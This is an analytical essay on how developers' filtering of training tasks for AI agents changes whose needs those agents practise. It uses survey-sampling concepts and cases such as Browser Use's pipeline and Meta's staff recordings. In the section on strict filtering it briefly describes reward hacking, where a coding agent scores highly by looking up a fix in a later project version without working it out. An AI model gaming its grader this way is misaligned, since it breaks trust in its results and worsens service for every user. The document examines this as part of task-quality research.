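# How developers' judgement in filtering training tasks shapes whom AI agents serve

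## How agent tasks are made and what a biased selection is

An AI agent is a language model connected to software that lets it carry out instructions through actions such as running commands, filling in web pages, editing files and sending messages. Developers train agents partly by giving them practice tasks and rewarding success. They choose these tasks by judging which requests look realistic, which are clear and safe enough to use, and which are hard enough to be worth practising. Often one engineer or a small team makes these judgements for a system that many people will use. If the chosen tasks resemble the needs of some users more than those of others, the agent may serve those users better.

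### Training on scored tasks

This practice uses reinforcement learning. Barber and Denain describe its parts in a 2026 article published by the research group Epoch AI. They interviewed 18 people at AI laboratories and their suppliers for the article. A task consists of an instruction and a grader, which may be a set of automatic tests or a second model scoring against a written rubric. The environment is whatever the agent works in, such as a folder of files, a copy of a shopping site or a simulated spreadsheet program. The agent attempts the task, the grader scores the attempt, and the training procedure adjusts the model to make the behaviour in high-scoring attempts more likely. *Environment Scaling for Interactive Agentic Experience Collection* (Huang, Li and colleagues, 2025) calls this cycle the generation–execution–feedback loop and illustrates it with an agent that schedules a conference.

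Many training methods compare several attempts at the same task. If an agent succeeds in three of eight attempts, the average score is three eighths. The successes score above this average and the failures below it, and the update moves the model towards what the successful attempts had in common. If all eight attempts succeed or all eight fail, every score equals the average and the comparison provides no training signal. Developers therefore have a technical reason to discard such tasks, regardless of their own preferences.

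Developers also have a financial reason to filter out bad tasks. Barber and Denain's interviewees mostly put the price of a task at $200 to $2,000. Their article cites an estimate by the company Mechanize that training uses around $2,400 of computing per task, so a bad task can waste more money than it cost to buy.

### One request on its way into training

A user might type "move my mother's appointment and tell the carer". A training task based on this request would go through the stages that Zhang (2026), in *Environment Scaling for Agentic RL*, repeatedly finds in systems that produce agent tasks: developers find a source, generate tasks from it, make them run, attach a grader, and filter the result before training.

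Developers first decide where to look for candidate tasks. DeepSeek, for instance, draws part of its pool from employees' and outside partners' everyday use of its model, according to *DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash* (2026). The appointment request enters such a pool only if one of those people looks after a parent, uses the agent to help with that care and shares the record. If a team generates tasks from a list of topics, the request appears only if the list includes family care or something close to it.

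The raw request cannot serve as a training task yet because it does not say which appointment the user means, what day would suit, who the carer is or how to reach them. A person or a model therefore rewrites it. The new version might include a simulated phone with one cardiology appointment in its calendar and one carer in its contacts. The instruction might become "Move the cardiology appointment to the first free slot on Thursday and text the carer the new time." The grader would check for the changed calendar entry and the sent text. AndroidWorld, a published set of phone tasks, similarly counts a messaging task as complete only when the phone's message database holds the intended message. Whoever rewrites the request, or writes the prompt for a model that does, decides which details to invent and what counts as success.

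The next step is the suitability filter, a rule or judgement that keeps tasks thought to be realistic, clear, safe to run and gradable. The user's original words could fail it because they are ambiguous, because the errand may need a login to a clinic's booking system, or because it involves contacting a real person. *Intern-S2-Preview* (2026), a report on a scientific agent model, lists unavailable logins and external transactions among its grounds for removing tasks. The rewritten version would probably pass, unless the curator thinks nobody would ask an agent to do such a thing.

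When there are hundreds of thousands of candidate tasks, developers often have a language model apply the suitability rules. People then exercise their judgement through the wording of those rules. An instruction to reject any task with more than one reasonable reading will remove the original appointment request and most requests phrased like it. A badly worded rule causes the same mistake throughout the pool, rather than the scattered mistakes a tired human reader would make. The outcome also depends on how the model interprets words like "realistic". People later check the model's verdicts and revise the rules. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes developers doing this with the help of expert annotators.

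The tasks then go through a difficulty filter, in which a reference model attempts each task several times and the curator keeps those it solves sometimes but not always. People choose the reference model, the number of attempts and the cut-offs. In Endless Terminals, a system Zhang describes, a strong model makes 16 attempts and the developers keep any task with at least one success. This removes roughly half of the tasks left after the building stage. Barber and Denain heard of minimum pass rates of around 2–3%, or one success in 64 or 128 attempts, and of tasks being discarded once their pass rate reaches about 70%.

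The appointment task can be filtered out for being too easy or too hard. A simple version, with one appointment and one carer, may be so easy that the model succeeds in all 16 attempts. A version that keeps the user's vagueness may fail all 16, because the grader accepts only one time slot, which the agent has no way to guess. Neither result reflects how much the errand matters to the people who need it. Dropping the easy version does no harm if the agent really can do the errand, but it may do some harm if the agent can do only the simple version.

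Last, somebody sets the mixture of tasks by choosing the categories, such as coding, spreadsheets and errands, and the share of each. If the appointment task goes into a category labelled "calendar", it shares that category's allotment with thousands of business meetings. Commercial priorities also affect the shares. The founder of one company that sells environments told Barber and Denain that laboratories concentrate on "what's valuable and what is quantifiable", and expected rapid growth in office workflows for that reason.

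### Four sources of tasks

The choice of source matters because no later filter can restore a request that never became a candidate. *Work Agents* (Xu, Du and colleagues, 2026), a survey of agents that do office and professional work, sorts published test sets by four kinds of source. The table adds how the appointment request might arise from each.

| Source | Examples | How the appointment request might arise | What limits coverage |
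|---|---|---|---|
| Expert design | GAIA (information-seeking questions), LegalBench (legal judgement) | A specialist thinks of it | The designer's idea of what people need |
| Conversion of real requests | SWE-bench (software problems reported on GitHub), SpreadsheetBench (questions from user forums) | A user once asked for it in a place where curators look | Who uses that place, and which requests survive filtering |
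| Construction inside a simulated environment | AndroidWorld (phones), OSWorld (desktop computers) | Someone builds a calendar and a messaging app, then asks what a person could do with them | What the environment contains and can check |
| Construction from professional workspaces | GDPval (tasks by occupational experts), TheAgentCompany (simulated company services) | It forms part of a receptionist's or care coordinator's job | High building and checking costs; unpaid work has no workspace |

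Xu and colleagues see a trade-off between control and realism. Experts can specify a task exactly but may leave out the conditions of a real request, while a task from a professional workspace keeps more of those conditions but costs more to build and check. Their classification covers tests, but training pools draw on similar material. Of the training systems in the same survey, WorkForge starts from experts' workflow plans, and daVinci-Env reconstructs tasks from changes to software repositories. Agent World Model generates simulated tools backed by databases, and WorkBorne uses collections of work files to build tasks in which the agent turns one document into the next.

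The last row of the table matters for the example because a son or daughter who arranges a parent's care has no employer, job description or shared drive. A curator who samples tasks by occupation can find the paid version of this work but may never come across the unpaid one.

### The survey researcher's terms

Survey researchers have long faced a similar problem when they try to learn about many people by asking a few. In the textbook *Bit by Bit*, Salganik explains their main terms using a failed poll. Before the 1936 US presidential election, the magazine *Literary Digest* posted ballots to 10 million people, mostly taken from telephone directories and car registrations. About 2.4 million replied, and they clearly favoured Alf Landon, but Franklin Roosevelt won in a landslide. Telephones and cars were still expensive, so the lists over-represented wealthier voters, who were more likely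 to support Landon.

The *target population* is the group the researcher wants to know about, here the voters of 1936. For an agent, it is all the needs the agent is meant to serve, weighted by how common or how important they are. Those two weightings can give quite different populations. Moving an appointment is presumably a more common request than checking whether two medicines are dangerous together, but a less important one. The developer has to choose a weighting, even if the choice is implicit and never written down.

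The *sampling frame* is the list or source from which the sample is drawn, such as the telephone directories or the log of employees' sessions with an agent. *Coverage error* arises when the frame leaves out part of the target population. The frame can also include items outside the target population, such as an artificial puzzle that no user would ever pose. *A Statistical Case Against Empirical Human-AI Alignment* (2025) calls this over-coverage. Salganik notes that coverage error spoils a result only when the people left out differ systematically from the people on the list. Leaving out family errands may therefore matter little if office scheduling requires the same skills, but it matters more if the errands involve things that office scheduling seldom does, such as acting on another person's behalf or coordinating with somebody who has no shared calendar.

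The *inclusion probability* of a task is its chance of being selected. In probability sampling, the standard method in social research, every member of the target population has a known chance above zero, as Salganik puts it. Lohr, in *Coverage and Sampling*, points out that randomness limits the investigator's discretion and protects against selection bias. The route the appointment request took offers no such protection. Its inclusion probability is zero if nobody in the frame ever makes the request. Otherwise it is unknown, because it depends on how a particular curator, or a model following that curator's rules, would have judged the request.

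*Item selection bias* is a systematic difference between the chosen items and the population they stand for, caused by the way they were chosen. A larger set does not remove it. The *Literary Digest* poll had roughly a thousand times as many replies as a modern political poll and still wrongly predicted that Landon would win. *Prediction-Powered Smoothing and Validation for Disaggregated AI Evaluation* (2026) argues that in tests of AI systems, the bias remains as the number of tasks grows if the analysis ignores how the tasks were selected, and that the graded results alone cannot reveal it. Candidate items can also drop out unevenly after selection. Only 24% of the people who received a *Literary Digest* ballot sent it back, and Landon's supporters were more likely to return it. Agent tasks can be lost in a similar way when nobody manages to turn a request into a gradable task.

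A training set need not mirror the population as a survey sample should, because its purpose is to teach the agent rather than to estimate something. For example, leaving out tasks that the agent already does perfectly makes the set unrepresentative but leaves no user worse off. The target population is therefore a better standard for judging the finished agent than for judging the training mix.

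### Omitted needs and misstated needs

A set of tasks can fail a user in two ways that look alike from outside. It may contain no task like the one the user needs done, or it may contain a task that is labelled as that need but describes something else. Survey researchers make the same distinction between errors of representation, which concern who is asked, and errors of measurement, which concern what can be learned from the answers. Salganik observes that perfecting either the sampling or the questions does not make up for flaws in the other.

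If the tidy appointment task survives every filter, a count by topic will show that the pool covers family care. But the grader checks only that a calendar entry was moved and a text was sent, while the user wanted someone to go with the mother to the clinic. An agent that picks a Thursday slot when the carer is off duty, and then texts the carer, earns full marks. Ten thousand tasks of this kind would give the agent a lot of practice at editing calendars without rewarding it for making sure that someone can go with the mother.

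The two faults also need different remedies. Collecting requests from a wider range of people can fill a gap in the set, but it does not fix a task whose grader checks the wrong thing. Showing a draft task to people who arrange care for a parent can expose a bad grader, though not needs that no draft mentions. A pipeline can also replace one fault with the other. A strict rule on clarity removes vague requests, so the needs behind them are missing from the set. Rewriting those requests keeps them in the set but may remove what made them difficult.

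### The chain from curator to user

The idea that a curator's judgement affects whom an agent serves depends on three claims, any of which could be false: the judgement changes the mix of tasks, the mix changes what the agent is good at, and the agent ends up more competent for some users than for others.

Curators would have little influence on the mix of tasks if different people kept much the same tasks from the same candidates, or if they rejected tasks at similar rates for every kind of need.

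There is some evidence that the mix of training tasks affects an agent's competence, although skills can transfer, and an agent that has practised moving business meetings may manage the mother's appointment perfectly well. Xu and colleagues compared agents trained in single-service environments with agents trained in CompoWorld, a system that builds environments out of several connected services. Both used the same base model, training procedure and number of example runs (1,000). The agent trained on single services succeeded on 12.83% of AutomationBench, a test of business workflows, and the agent trained on connected services succeeded on 33.33%. The appointment request also spans two services, a calendar and a messaging app. However, these agents learned by imitating example runs, and the comparison tested the effect of task structure rather than a curator's taste.

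Finally, an agent that is better at some tasks than others serves people unequally only if their needs differ. If everyone asked for the same mix of things, a weakness at family errands would affect everyone equally. It affects people who look after relatives more if they ask for such errands more often, or if their requests more often depend on the details that a tidy task leaves out. Each of these claims needs its own evidence, because two curators may choose very different tasks and the agents trained on those tasks may still handle the mother's appointment equally well.

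## Who filters training tasks, and by what rules

Barber and Denain list four kinds of organisation that make and choose training tasks: specialised start-ups, older data suppliers such as Surge and Mercor, the AI laboratories' own teams, and software companies that probably help to build environments around their own products. Data suppliers can staff a project faster than a laboratory could hire; as one founder put it, "they have the guys". A software company knows the unusual cases in its own product better than anyone, but tasks built with its help will presumably reflect what its existing customers do.

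One founder rated knowledge of the field and skill at writing prompts above machine-learning expertise for this work. A researcher added "product sense", because "you want to know how people are actually using these tools". Another thought that a very heavy user of Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, might judge the limits of current models better than an AI researcher. Product sense helps people reject tasks that no user would pose, but those who spend all day with a coding agent know best how people like themselves use one. Barber and Denain don't report testing whether such people pick tasks closer to ordinary use.

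The interviewees also wanted a spread of difficulty. One suggested a pool with some tasks at a 0% pass rate, some at 5% and some at 30%, since tasks that are too hard at first can become learnable during training. A founder distrusted tasks with a 0% pass rate unless a second person had solved them independently, because they might be impossible. One researcher wanted tasks to be similar enough to draw on common skills, which would count against tasks that serve a need unlike the others in the pool. The interviews cover what sellers and buyers look for in tasks, but not how often tasks meet those criteria.

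### A pipeline that starts from real requests

*How we Made Scalable Long-Horizon RL Environments for Browser Use*, by Yue, describes the pipeline at Browser Use, a company that makes software with which an AI agent operates a web browser. The company builds training tasks from what people have asked that software to do, so that every task is "something a person actually wanted done". The tasks therefore come only from people who already use a browser agent. The company excludes traffic that it has no right to sell or that a restricted data-use agreement covers. Customers who insist on such agreements may be those with sensitive work, such as hospitals or banks, but Yue does not say who they are.

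| Step | Share kept | Tasks left |
|---|---|---|
| Raw submissions | | Several hundred million |
| Merge near-duplicates | Roughly 2–5% | About 10 million |
| Draw a sample | About 1% | 100,000 |
| Suitability filter | About 13% | 13,000 |
| Personal-data check | About 93% | 12,100 |
| Difficulty screen | About 40% | 4,800 |

The counts from the third row down are calculated from Yue's rounded percentages, treating the 1% as a share of the ten million distinct tasks. About 5% of the sample remains after the difficulty screen (0.13 × 0.93 × 0.40 ≈ 0.048). Browser Use then writes a rubric for each task and drops 20% of the tasks that have one because the rubric or the measurement is faulty. If every task that passed the difficulty screen got a rubric, about 3,900 of the 100,000 would remain.

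The suitability filter removes most of the tasks that are discarded, and it is based on a small amount of human judgement. In a twelve-hour sprint, Browser Use staff marked 900 tasks as suitable, unsuitable or uncertain and recorded a reason for each. They used their experience with benchmarks, the published test sets for comparing models, to pick tasks that were both suitable and hard. Yue does not say how many people took part, but one person would have had 48 seconds per task, and three people dividing the tasks would have had about two and a half minutes.

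An agent built on Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 then used the written reasons and most of the labels to look for a prompt that would make a cheaper model, Google's Gemini 3 Flash, give the same verdicts as the staff. The agent went through 21 versions. The final prompt agreed with the staff on 77% of tasks, and on 81% of the tenth of the set that Browser Use had held back for a last check. The filter cost about $20 per thousand suitable tasks found, or roughly $260 for a sample of 100,000.

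The 81% agreement was measured on the sealed tenth, which holds only about 90 tasks. Its margin of error is therefore about eight points either way, and its advantage over 77% could easily be due to chance. Raw agreement also depends on how many tasks the staff accepted, which Yue does not report. If they had accepted 13% of the 900, a filter that rejected everything would have agreed with them 87% of the time. The share of suitable tasks in the labelled set was probably higher than 13%.

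If the 19% disagreement on the sealed tasks held across the whole sample, staff and model would differ on 190 of every 1,000 tasks. The model keeps only 130 of every 1,000, so at most 130 of those disagreements could be over tasks it kept. The staff would therefore have kept at least 60 tasks that the model rejected.

When Browser Use tried larger models with the same prompt, they rejected tasks that the staff had accepted. Choosing one of those models would have produced a smaller pool, and perhaps a different mix, from the same written rule. Yue does not break the disagreements down by topic or report a second set of labels from people outside the company. The percentages measure how well a model copies the staff's judgement, so we don't know whether other people would have judged the tasks the same way.

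### What each rule is for and what it may remove

Yue gives a reason for most of the rules, and the purposes below come from that account unless marked as guesses. Because Yue does not publish the rejected tasks, any statement below about the needs a rule may remove is an inference.

Merging duplicates removes repeated requests, which make up most of the traffic, but it also discards the record of how common each request is. If 50,000 people ask for the cheapest flight to Madrid and one person asks for a dentist with step-free access, both requests have the same chance of entering the sample. Merging therefore favours unusual requests, unless it treats the request for step-free access as a near-copy of many ordinary requests for a dentist.

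The English-only rule drops any task that is "not confidently English". Yue lists it among the rules against tasks that an outside party could not run or should not see, and English tasks are presumably easier for the company and its buyers to check. The rule removes every request written in another language, and it may also remove requests that mix languages or short ones that consist largely of foreign names. This excludes some tasks on other countries' websites, because someone who writes in Portuguese is more likely to need a Portuguese tax site or pharmacy. Requests in English about other countries can survive, and Browser Use adapts its invented personal details to the country concerned.

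Some basic rules that look purely technical also exclude certain kinds of work. Browser Use drops tasks that point to local files or local network addresses, since nobody else could run them, and this removes work on people's own documents and on companies' internal systems. It also drops tasks shorter than 25 characters, which excludes requests such as "Cancel my gym membership" (24 characters).

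That request would also fail for a more important reason. The suitability filter removes tasks that require destructive or irreversible actions on live sites, such as submitting a form or making a purchase, because no one can repeat them on every run. The pipeline makes up to eight screening attempts at a task and then has nine models attempt it twice each, so a request to file a complaint with a landlord could send up to 26 complaints before any training began. The rule is reasonable on those grounds, but it may remove a large class of errands, such as booking, applying, paying, cancelling and claiming. The remaining tasks tend to involve finding and comparing information, while someone who wants help with a benefits application usually needs the form sent. Simulated websites would allow such actions, but Browser Use avoids these sites because Yue thinks they lack the properties that make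 the live web hard.

Developers remove vague requests because no grader can decide whether an attempt succeeded. If two agents interpret the same request differently, no single rubric can grade both correctly. Removing these requests is most likely to disadvantage people who do not know the usual terms for what they want, or who expect the agent to ask them a question. Browser Use keeps some of these tasks by specifying what counts as done, but the agent then no longer has to find out what the user meant.

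Browser Use removed far more tasks for being too easy than for being impossible. Staff first looked for requests that a search engine could answer. A reference model, MiniMax M3, then attempted the remaining tasks to screen them for difficulty. In one test group, Browser Use discarded the 26% of tasks it classed as too easy and the 24% it classed as "upper-mid", while only 7% were impossible. Easy tasks do not help separate strong models from weak ones. However, simple requests may come disproportionately from newcomers. MiniMax M3's success on these requests does not guarantee that the finished agent will handle them, because buyers may train a different model.

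The personal-data check protects the people behind the requests. Of the tasks that had passed the suitability filter, 88.4% needed no change and 4.4% needed only a substitution, such as an invented name for a real one. Browser Use discarded 3.3% and set aside 3.9% for review. These last two groups probably include requests that depend on personal facts, such as checking whether a particular person qualifies for a visa. The true loss is larger, because staff had already treated personal information as one reason to call a task unsuitable.

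Finally, Browser Use removes tasks whose answer depends on a future event or on fast-changing data, because a rubric that was right in March may be wrong in April. This rule could exclude requests about today's trains, this week's job vacancies or the next free appointment. Tasks about live market prices are kept at a lower priority, so the curator has some discretion over which tasks with changing answers to keep.

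### Employees as a source of tasks

Browser Use at least starts from customers. Developers can also record their own staff. DeepSeek, for example, draws on its employees' everyday use of its model. Meta planned to record much more. In April 2026 it told US employees it would install software on their work computers to capture mouse movements, clicks, keystrokes and some screenshots for AI training, according to a memo seen by Reuters and described by Roytburg (2026) in *Meta will start tracking employees’ screens and keystrokes to train AI tools*, for *Fortune*. The software was to run on a fixed list of work applications and websites. A spokesperson told *Fortune* that agents for everyday computer tasks need "real examples of how people actually use them".

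Meta drew its sample of computer users from its own US staff. Mark Zuckerberg, the chief executive, explained the choice at a staff meeting on 30 April. In leaked audio quoted by South (2026), in *We’re Studying You to Figure Out How to Make This All More Effective*, he said that models learn from "watching really smart people do things", and that Meta's employees were on average more intelligent than other people who might do the tasks. Skilled demonstrators may well show a model the best way to do a job, but the jobs these employees demonstrate are those of a technology company.

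How much it matters that the recordings come from Meta's staff depends on what the model is supposed to learn. Meta wanted to correct weaknesses in basic operations such as using drop-down menus and keyboard shortcuts, and a drop-down menu works much the same way in a hospital as at Meta. The choice of whom to record would matter more if developers also used the recordings to decide which tasks agents should practise. The training tasks would then cover the needs of patients, shopkeepers and retired people only where these overlapped with the needs of Meta's staff.

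Employees worried that the programme would capture passwords, immigration documents and credit card details, and more than 1,800 signed a petition against it, according to Business Standard's *Meta tried to turn employee activity into AI data. The plan backfired* (2026). In June Meta let employees pause recording for up to 30 minutes during sensitive tasks. This was a reasonable concession, but it meant that the recordings would tend to lack those tasks.

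Meta halted the programme on 22 June because sensitive employee data had become readable across the company, according to The Next Web's *Meta pauses its employee mouse-tracking program over data-security fears* (2026). It was still suspended two months later. Meta has indicated that participation would be optional if the programme returned, so the recordings would then come only from volunteers. The company has not said whether it trained any model on the recordings, so the case shows which data source Meta chose but not whether that choice affected an agent.

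Other developers look for records of past work. Roytburg also mentions a January 2026 report that OpenAI had asked contractors, through the data company Handshake AI, to upload real presentations and spreadsheets from earlier jobs after removing confidential material. This draws on more than one company's staff, but it still favours jobs that produce files, and files that remain useful without the confidential parts.

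### Many tasks from a few seeds

Developers who lack enough real material can write a few tasks by hand and use models to generate more from them. *Sage-A1.5* (2026), a report from Shanghai Artificial Intelligence Laboratory, describes a pool that grew from a few dozen handmade tasks to more than a thousand professional workflow environments. A builder model takes an existing task and changes at least two of its features, such as the data, the operations or the required deliverable. A second model reviews the result without access to the builder's reasoning. A third compares the new task with the one it was based on and rejects the new task if it has serious defects. Tasks that pass become starting points for the next round.

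With 40 seeds, each would have about 25 descendants. The Sage team writes that the descendants extend well beyond the scope of the seeds and grow more diverse with every round, but its description of the pipeline includes no measurement of diversity. The team also caps the share of training examples from any one family or domain, which prevents a seed with many descendants from dominating. However, the pipeline decides whether to admit a new task by comparing it with its parent, not with a sample of what users ask for, so a need far from every seed is included only if a variation happens to reach it.

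The report says a useful task must run in a real environment, allow an objective check, and "mirror professional work as it is actually practiced". Its account of the pipeline does not explain how the reviewing models recognise actual practice, or how many candidates they rejected as unrealistic. The word "professional" already narrows the target population. The team measures ability at such work with a test covering 55 subdomains of non-physical industries, defined with reference to US occupational categories.

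Prime Intellect's *General Agent* (2026) leaves even the choice of subject to a model. The company ran more than 1,000 copies of the language model GLM-5.1 in parallel over several days, "with barely any supervision", and instructed each to pick a novel domain and invent a database, tools and tasks for it. A second model, GPT-5-mini, attempted each task 20 times, and the system kept only tasks whose pass rate fell within a set range. This produced 4,504 tasks in 1,040 domains. Asking for novelty spreads tasks over many subjects, but it doesn't give more weight to subjects that concern more people.

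People's ideas of realism entered this system through the written procedure, which allows a task to be made harder by adding two to five misspellings or grammatical errors to the instruction. Models supplied the other details, some of them odd. In the hardest task about a day spa, a pregnant customer asks for a massage with soft pressure and says there is no need to check with her before booking. The database lists a "Prenatal Massage" at medium pressure and a "Couples Massage" at light pressure, and the task counts the couples massage as correct. A human receptionist might have chosen the prenatal massage or rung the customer. An agent that practises on this task learns to trust the database field and not to ask the customer.

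A model can evidently still learn something general about using tools from invented tasks like these. When Prime Intellect trained another model on GLM-5.1's runs through the tasks, that model's score on BFCL, a test of whether models call software tools correctly, rose from 18.9% to 52.3%. BFCL does not measure whether the model got better at the errands of any particular group.

### The preference for well-paid work

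Curators who cannot cover every task commonly prioritise by the monetary value of the work. In *Your Tasks Are Not Grounded in Economic Reality*, Auriel advises task builders to consult US labour statistics and find out how many people do a job and how they spend their day. Within a job, Auriel recommends work worth $200 an hour, such as negotiating strategy and assessing compliance risks, over work worth $15 an hour, such as filling in templates, reformatting documents and basic data entry.

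A good argument for this advice is that a wage is evidence that somebody wants the work done, and it does not depend on the curator's imagination. Looking up how many people do a job also helps define the target population. But the two parts of the advice can conflict, because counting workers favours common jobs, while the hourly rate favours the best-paid hours within them. A data-entry clerk's whole working day may fall into the $15 class, and unpaid care has no hourly rate.

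Auriel is one practitioner writing on a personal page, but others describe the same priority. The founder who spoke to Barber and Denain said that laboratories, as buyers, concentrate on what is valuable and quantifiable, and the Sage team describes its workflow tasks as "economically valuable".

### The case for strict filtering

Curators have strong reasons to reject most of the tasks they see. Barber and Denain's interviewees consistently named resistance to reward hacking, where an agent gets a high score without doing the job, as the most important quality of a task. For example, a coding agent might look up the fix in a later version of the project instead of working it out. Training then reinforces the cheating, which makes the agent worse for every user, including those whose needs a strict filter would have left out. One founder said that checking a task for ways to cheat takes "many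 many iterations".

A faulty grader can also mark down correct work. In Yue's example, an agent wrongly but confidently states that a page has seven listings. A model that grades one attempt at a time cannot check this, so it may write the number into the rubric as a fact, and later agents then lose marks for the correct answer. Repeated rounds of grading did not fix the problem, and on hard tasks the grading model was still changing the rubric after 59% of attempts in the ninth round. Browser Use now has one agent read all 18 attempts at a task and check the facts on the live site before it writes the final rubric.

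Poor tasks also waste computing, and quality control is hard to buy. One researcher told Barber and Denain that it is hard to be sure contractors are not having a language model write the tasks. A curator who doubts a task has a strong incentive to drop it and move on to the next.

These arguments support strict checks on graders and on whether a task can run, but they give less support to rejecting a task because its subject seems unlikely or unimportant. Some rejections are also avoidable. By substituting invented personal details, Browser Use saved 4.4% of tasks, more than the 3.3% its personal-data check discarded. The company also gave tasks that MiniMax M3 had never solved to a stronger model, Claude Opus 4.8, which completed about a third of them in one batch. A stricter rule that rejected every task M3 had never solved would have cost less, but it would have discarded these solvable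 tasks as impossible.

Sometimes developers exclude tasks for practical reasons that have little to do with their judgement. In *Training LLM Agents to Automate LLM Post-Training with RSI-Dojo*, Gao, Yu and colleagues (2026) turned datasets from research papers and an evaluation platform into tasks for agents that train other models. From 547 candidates, they got only 315 tasks to run, after splitting some datasets into several tasks and discarding very small ones. Their filters for reliability and difficulty then removed 34 more. One filter kept a task only if the scores of GPT-5-mini and a much smaller model differed by at least ten percentage points.

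Readers cannot tell from counts like these which needs were filtered out. Browser Use's suitability filter rejects 87% of candidates. If it rejected price comparisons and benefits applications at the same rate, their proportions in the pool would not change. If it rejected 80% of the price comparisons and 99% of the benefits applications, a pool that started with equal numbers of each would end up with twenty price comparisons for every benefits application. Telling these cases apart requires the rejected tasks, sorted by need, and preferably a record of who rejected them. Browser Use has released 200 tasks from its pipeline, all of which had passed its filtering.

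## How filtering changes the mix of needs an agent practises

When a filter accepts some groups' tasks more often than others', the new mix of needs in the training pool depends on two numbers for each group: its share of all requests, p_g, and the rate at which the filter accepts its tasks, a_g. After filtering, the share of group g is

p_g × a_g ÷ (the sum of p × a over all groups).

The product p_g × a_g is the fraction of all requests that come from group g and pass the filter. Dividing it by the sum of these products over all groups gives group g's share of the tasks that remain.

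### An example with three groups

Suppose an agent receives requests from programmers, office staff, and people with irregular personal errands, such as moving a parent's clinic appointment. The table uses invented numbers to show how two filters affect 10,000 requests.

| | Programmers | Office staff | Personal errands | All |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Requests | 2,000 (20%) | 5,000 (50%) | 3,000 (30%) | 10,000 |
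| Suitability filter accepts | 40% | 13% | 5% | 16% |
| Tasks left | 800 (50%) | 650 (41%) | 150 (9%) | 1,600 |
| Difficulty filter accepts | 50% | 40% | 20% | 43% |
| Tasks left | 400 (58%) | 260 (38%) | 30 (4%) | 690 |

Before filtering, there are three personal tasks for every two from programmers. Afterwards, there are more than 13 programmers' tasks for every personal one. A programmer's task is eight times as likely as a personal one to pass the suitability filter, and two and a half times as likely to pass the difficulty filter. That makes it 20 times as likely to pass both, although nobody set out to exclude personal tasks.

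### The covariance result

A filter can also change the mix within a group. Suppose half of the 3,000 personal errands require the agent to ask the user a question, and the suitability filter accepts 1% of those and 9% of the others. It still accepts 5% of personal errands overall, but only a tenth of those it accepts require a question. Giving personal errands a larger share of the pool afterwards would not change that proportion.

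Survey statisticians have a formula that covers both kinds of change. Eckman, Plank and Kreuter (2024), in *Position*, argue more generally that their field's methods can improve AI training data. To apply the formula to tasks, give each candidate a value G for some feature, such as the number of steps it takes, or 1 if it is a personal errand and 0 if it is not. Let R be 1 if the filter accepts the task and 0 if it rejects it. The mean of G among accepted tasks is then mean(R × G) ÷ mean(R). Subtracting the mean of G among all candidates gives

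accepted mean − population mean = (mean(R × G) − mean(R) × mean(G)) ÷ mean(R).

The numerator is the covariance of acceptance and the feature G. It is positive if the filter tends to accept tasks with high values of G and negative if it tends to reject them. The denominator is the overall acceptance rate. For personal errands at the suitability filter, the covariance is 0.015 − 0.16 × 0.30 = −0.033. Dividing by 0.16 gives −0.206, the fall in their share from 30% to 9.4%.

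Meng (2018), in *Statistical Paradises and Paradoxes in Big Data (I)*, derives this identity for samples of people and shows that it holds exactly, however the sample was selected. Bethlehem (2009), in *Can We Make Official Statistics with Self-Selection Web Surveys?*, gives the formula as an approximation for surveys in which each person has an unknown probability of taking part.

If the sampling frame leaves a group out completely, the error in the estimated mean is the share of the population left out multiplied by the difference between the mean of those included and the mean of those left out. Suppose an English-only rule removes 20% of requests, and that 10% of English requests but 60% of requests in other languages concern government services. Government services then account for 20% of all requests but only 10% of those left in the pool.

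### Why more tasks do not remove the error

Putting a hundred times as many candidates through the same filter would not reduce the error, because the covariance and the acceptance rate would stay the same. Only the random variation would shrink. With 1,600 accepted tasks, the share of personal errands would typically vary by about 0.7 percentage points around 9.4%. With 160,000, it would vary by about 0.07 points, still around 9.4% rather than 30%.

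Meng rewrites the error as the product of three terms: the correlation between selection and the feature, the feature's standard deviation, and √((1 − f) ÷ f), where f is the fraction of the population selected. Survey data from the 2016 US presidential election suggested a correlation of only about −0.005 between responding and intending to vote for Donald Trump. Meng calculates that even with so small a correlation, answers from 2.3 million people (1% of eligible voters) would estimate Trump's support no more accurately than a simple random sample of about 400.

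Bethlehem uses the acceptance rate to calculate the largest possible systematic error, which is √(1 ÷ acceptance rate − 1) standard deviations of the feature. This limit is 8.6 standard deviations for a Dutch web survey that 170,000 of 12.8 million adults volunteered to complete, and 0.65 for a properly sampled survey with a 70% response rate. It would be 2.6 for Browser Use's suitability filter, which accepts 13% of tasks. The actual error can be smaller, and a filter that rejects 87% of tasks introduces no systematic error in a feature if its rejections are unrelated to that feature.

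### What a difficulty filter favours

The acceptance rates of a difficulty filter depend on what the agent can already do. The usual reason for having such a filter comes from Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), a widely used training method in which the "group" is a set of attempts at one task, not a group of users. Each attempt receives an advantage:

advantage = (score − mean score of the attempts) ÷ standard deviation of the scores.

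With three successes in eight attempts, each success has an advantage of about +1.3 and each failure about −0.8. When all the attempts get the same score, every advantage is zero, so the task provides no training signal.

For a task with pass rate s, the chance that n attempts include both successes and failures is 1 − sⁿ − (1 − s)ⁿ. With eight attempts, this chance is 99% for a task the agent solves half the time. *DRIFT* (2026) calculates that it is at least 83.2% for pass rates between 20% and 80%. For a task the agent solves one time in twenty, it is only 34%.

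The pass rate also affects how strongly a task influences the model. *Don't Let Gains FADE* (Decugis, O'Brien and colleagues, 2026) gives a task's weight as s × (1 − s), where s is the pass rate, in a version of GRPO that does not divide by the standard deviation. A task solved half the time therefore counts about five times as much as one solved one time in twenty. In the paper's experiments on software tasks, this method "makes easy prompts easier and leaves hard ones behind".

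Developers often discard uninformative tasks during training. The training system *DAPO* (2025) keeps drawing tasks until it has filled a batch with ones the current model solved on some attempts but not all. *Reinforce-Ada* (2025) argues that this biases training towards "a narrow band of mid-difficulty problems", and proposes giving harder tasks more attempts instead.

Difficulty filtering favours needs that the agent already partly meets, which may not be those of the group it serves best. If the agent solves many programming tasks some of the time and nearly always fails at personal errands, the filter keeps a larger share of the programming tasks than of the errands. The agent then improves at programming but keeps failing at errands. If it instead solves nearly all programming tasks every time, the filter discards them as too easy, and other groups' tasks make up more of the training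 mix.

*Multi-Task GRPO* (Ramesh, Ji and colleagues, 2026) reports a shift of this kind in a small model trained on three sorts of puzzle: arithmetic, logic grids, and pattern-finding puzzles known as ARC. ARC puzzles produced identical scores far more often than logic grids did, so after filtering removed these uninformative puzzles, ARC made up a much smaller part of the training batches than intended. The share formula predicts this. If a developer draws two kinds of task equally often and gets mixed results on 80% of one kind and 20% of the other, the filtered batch will be split 80 to 20.

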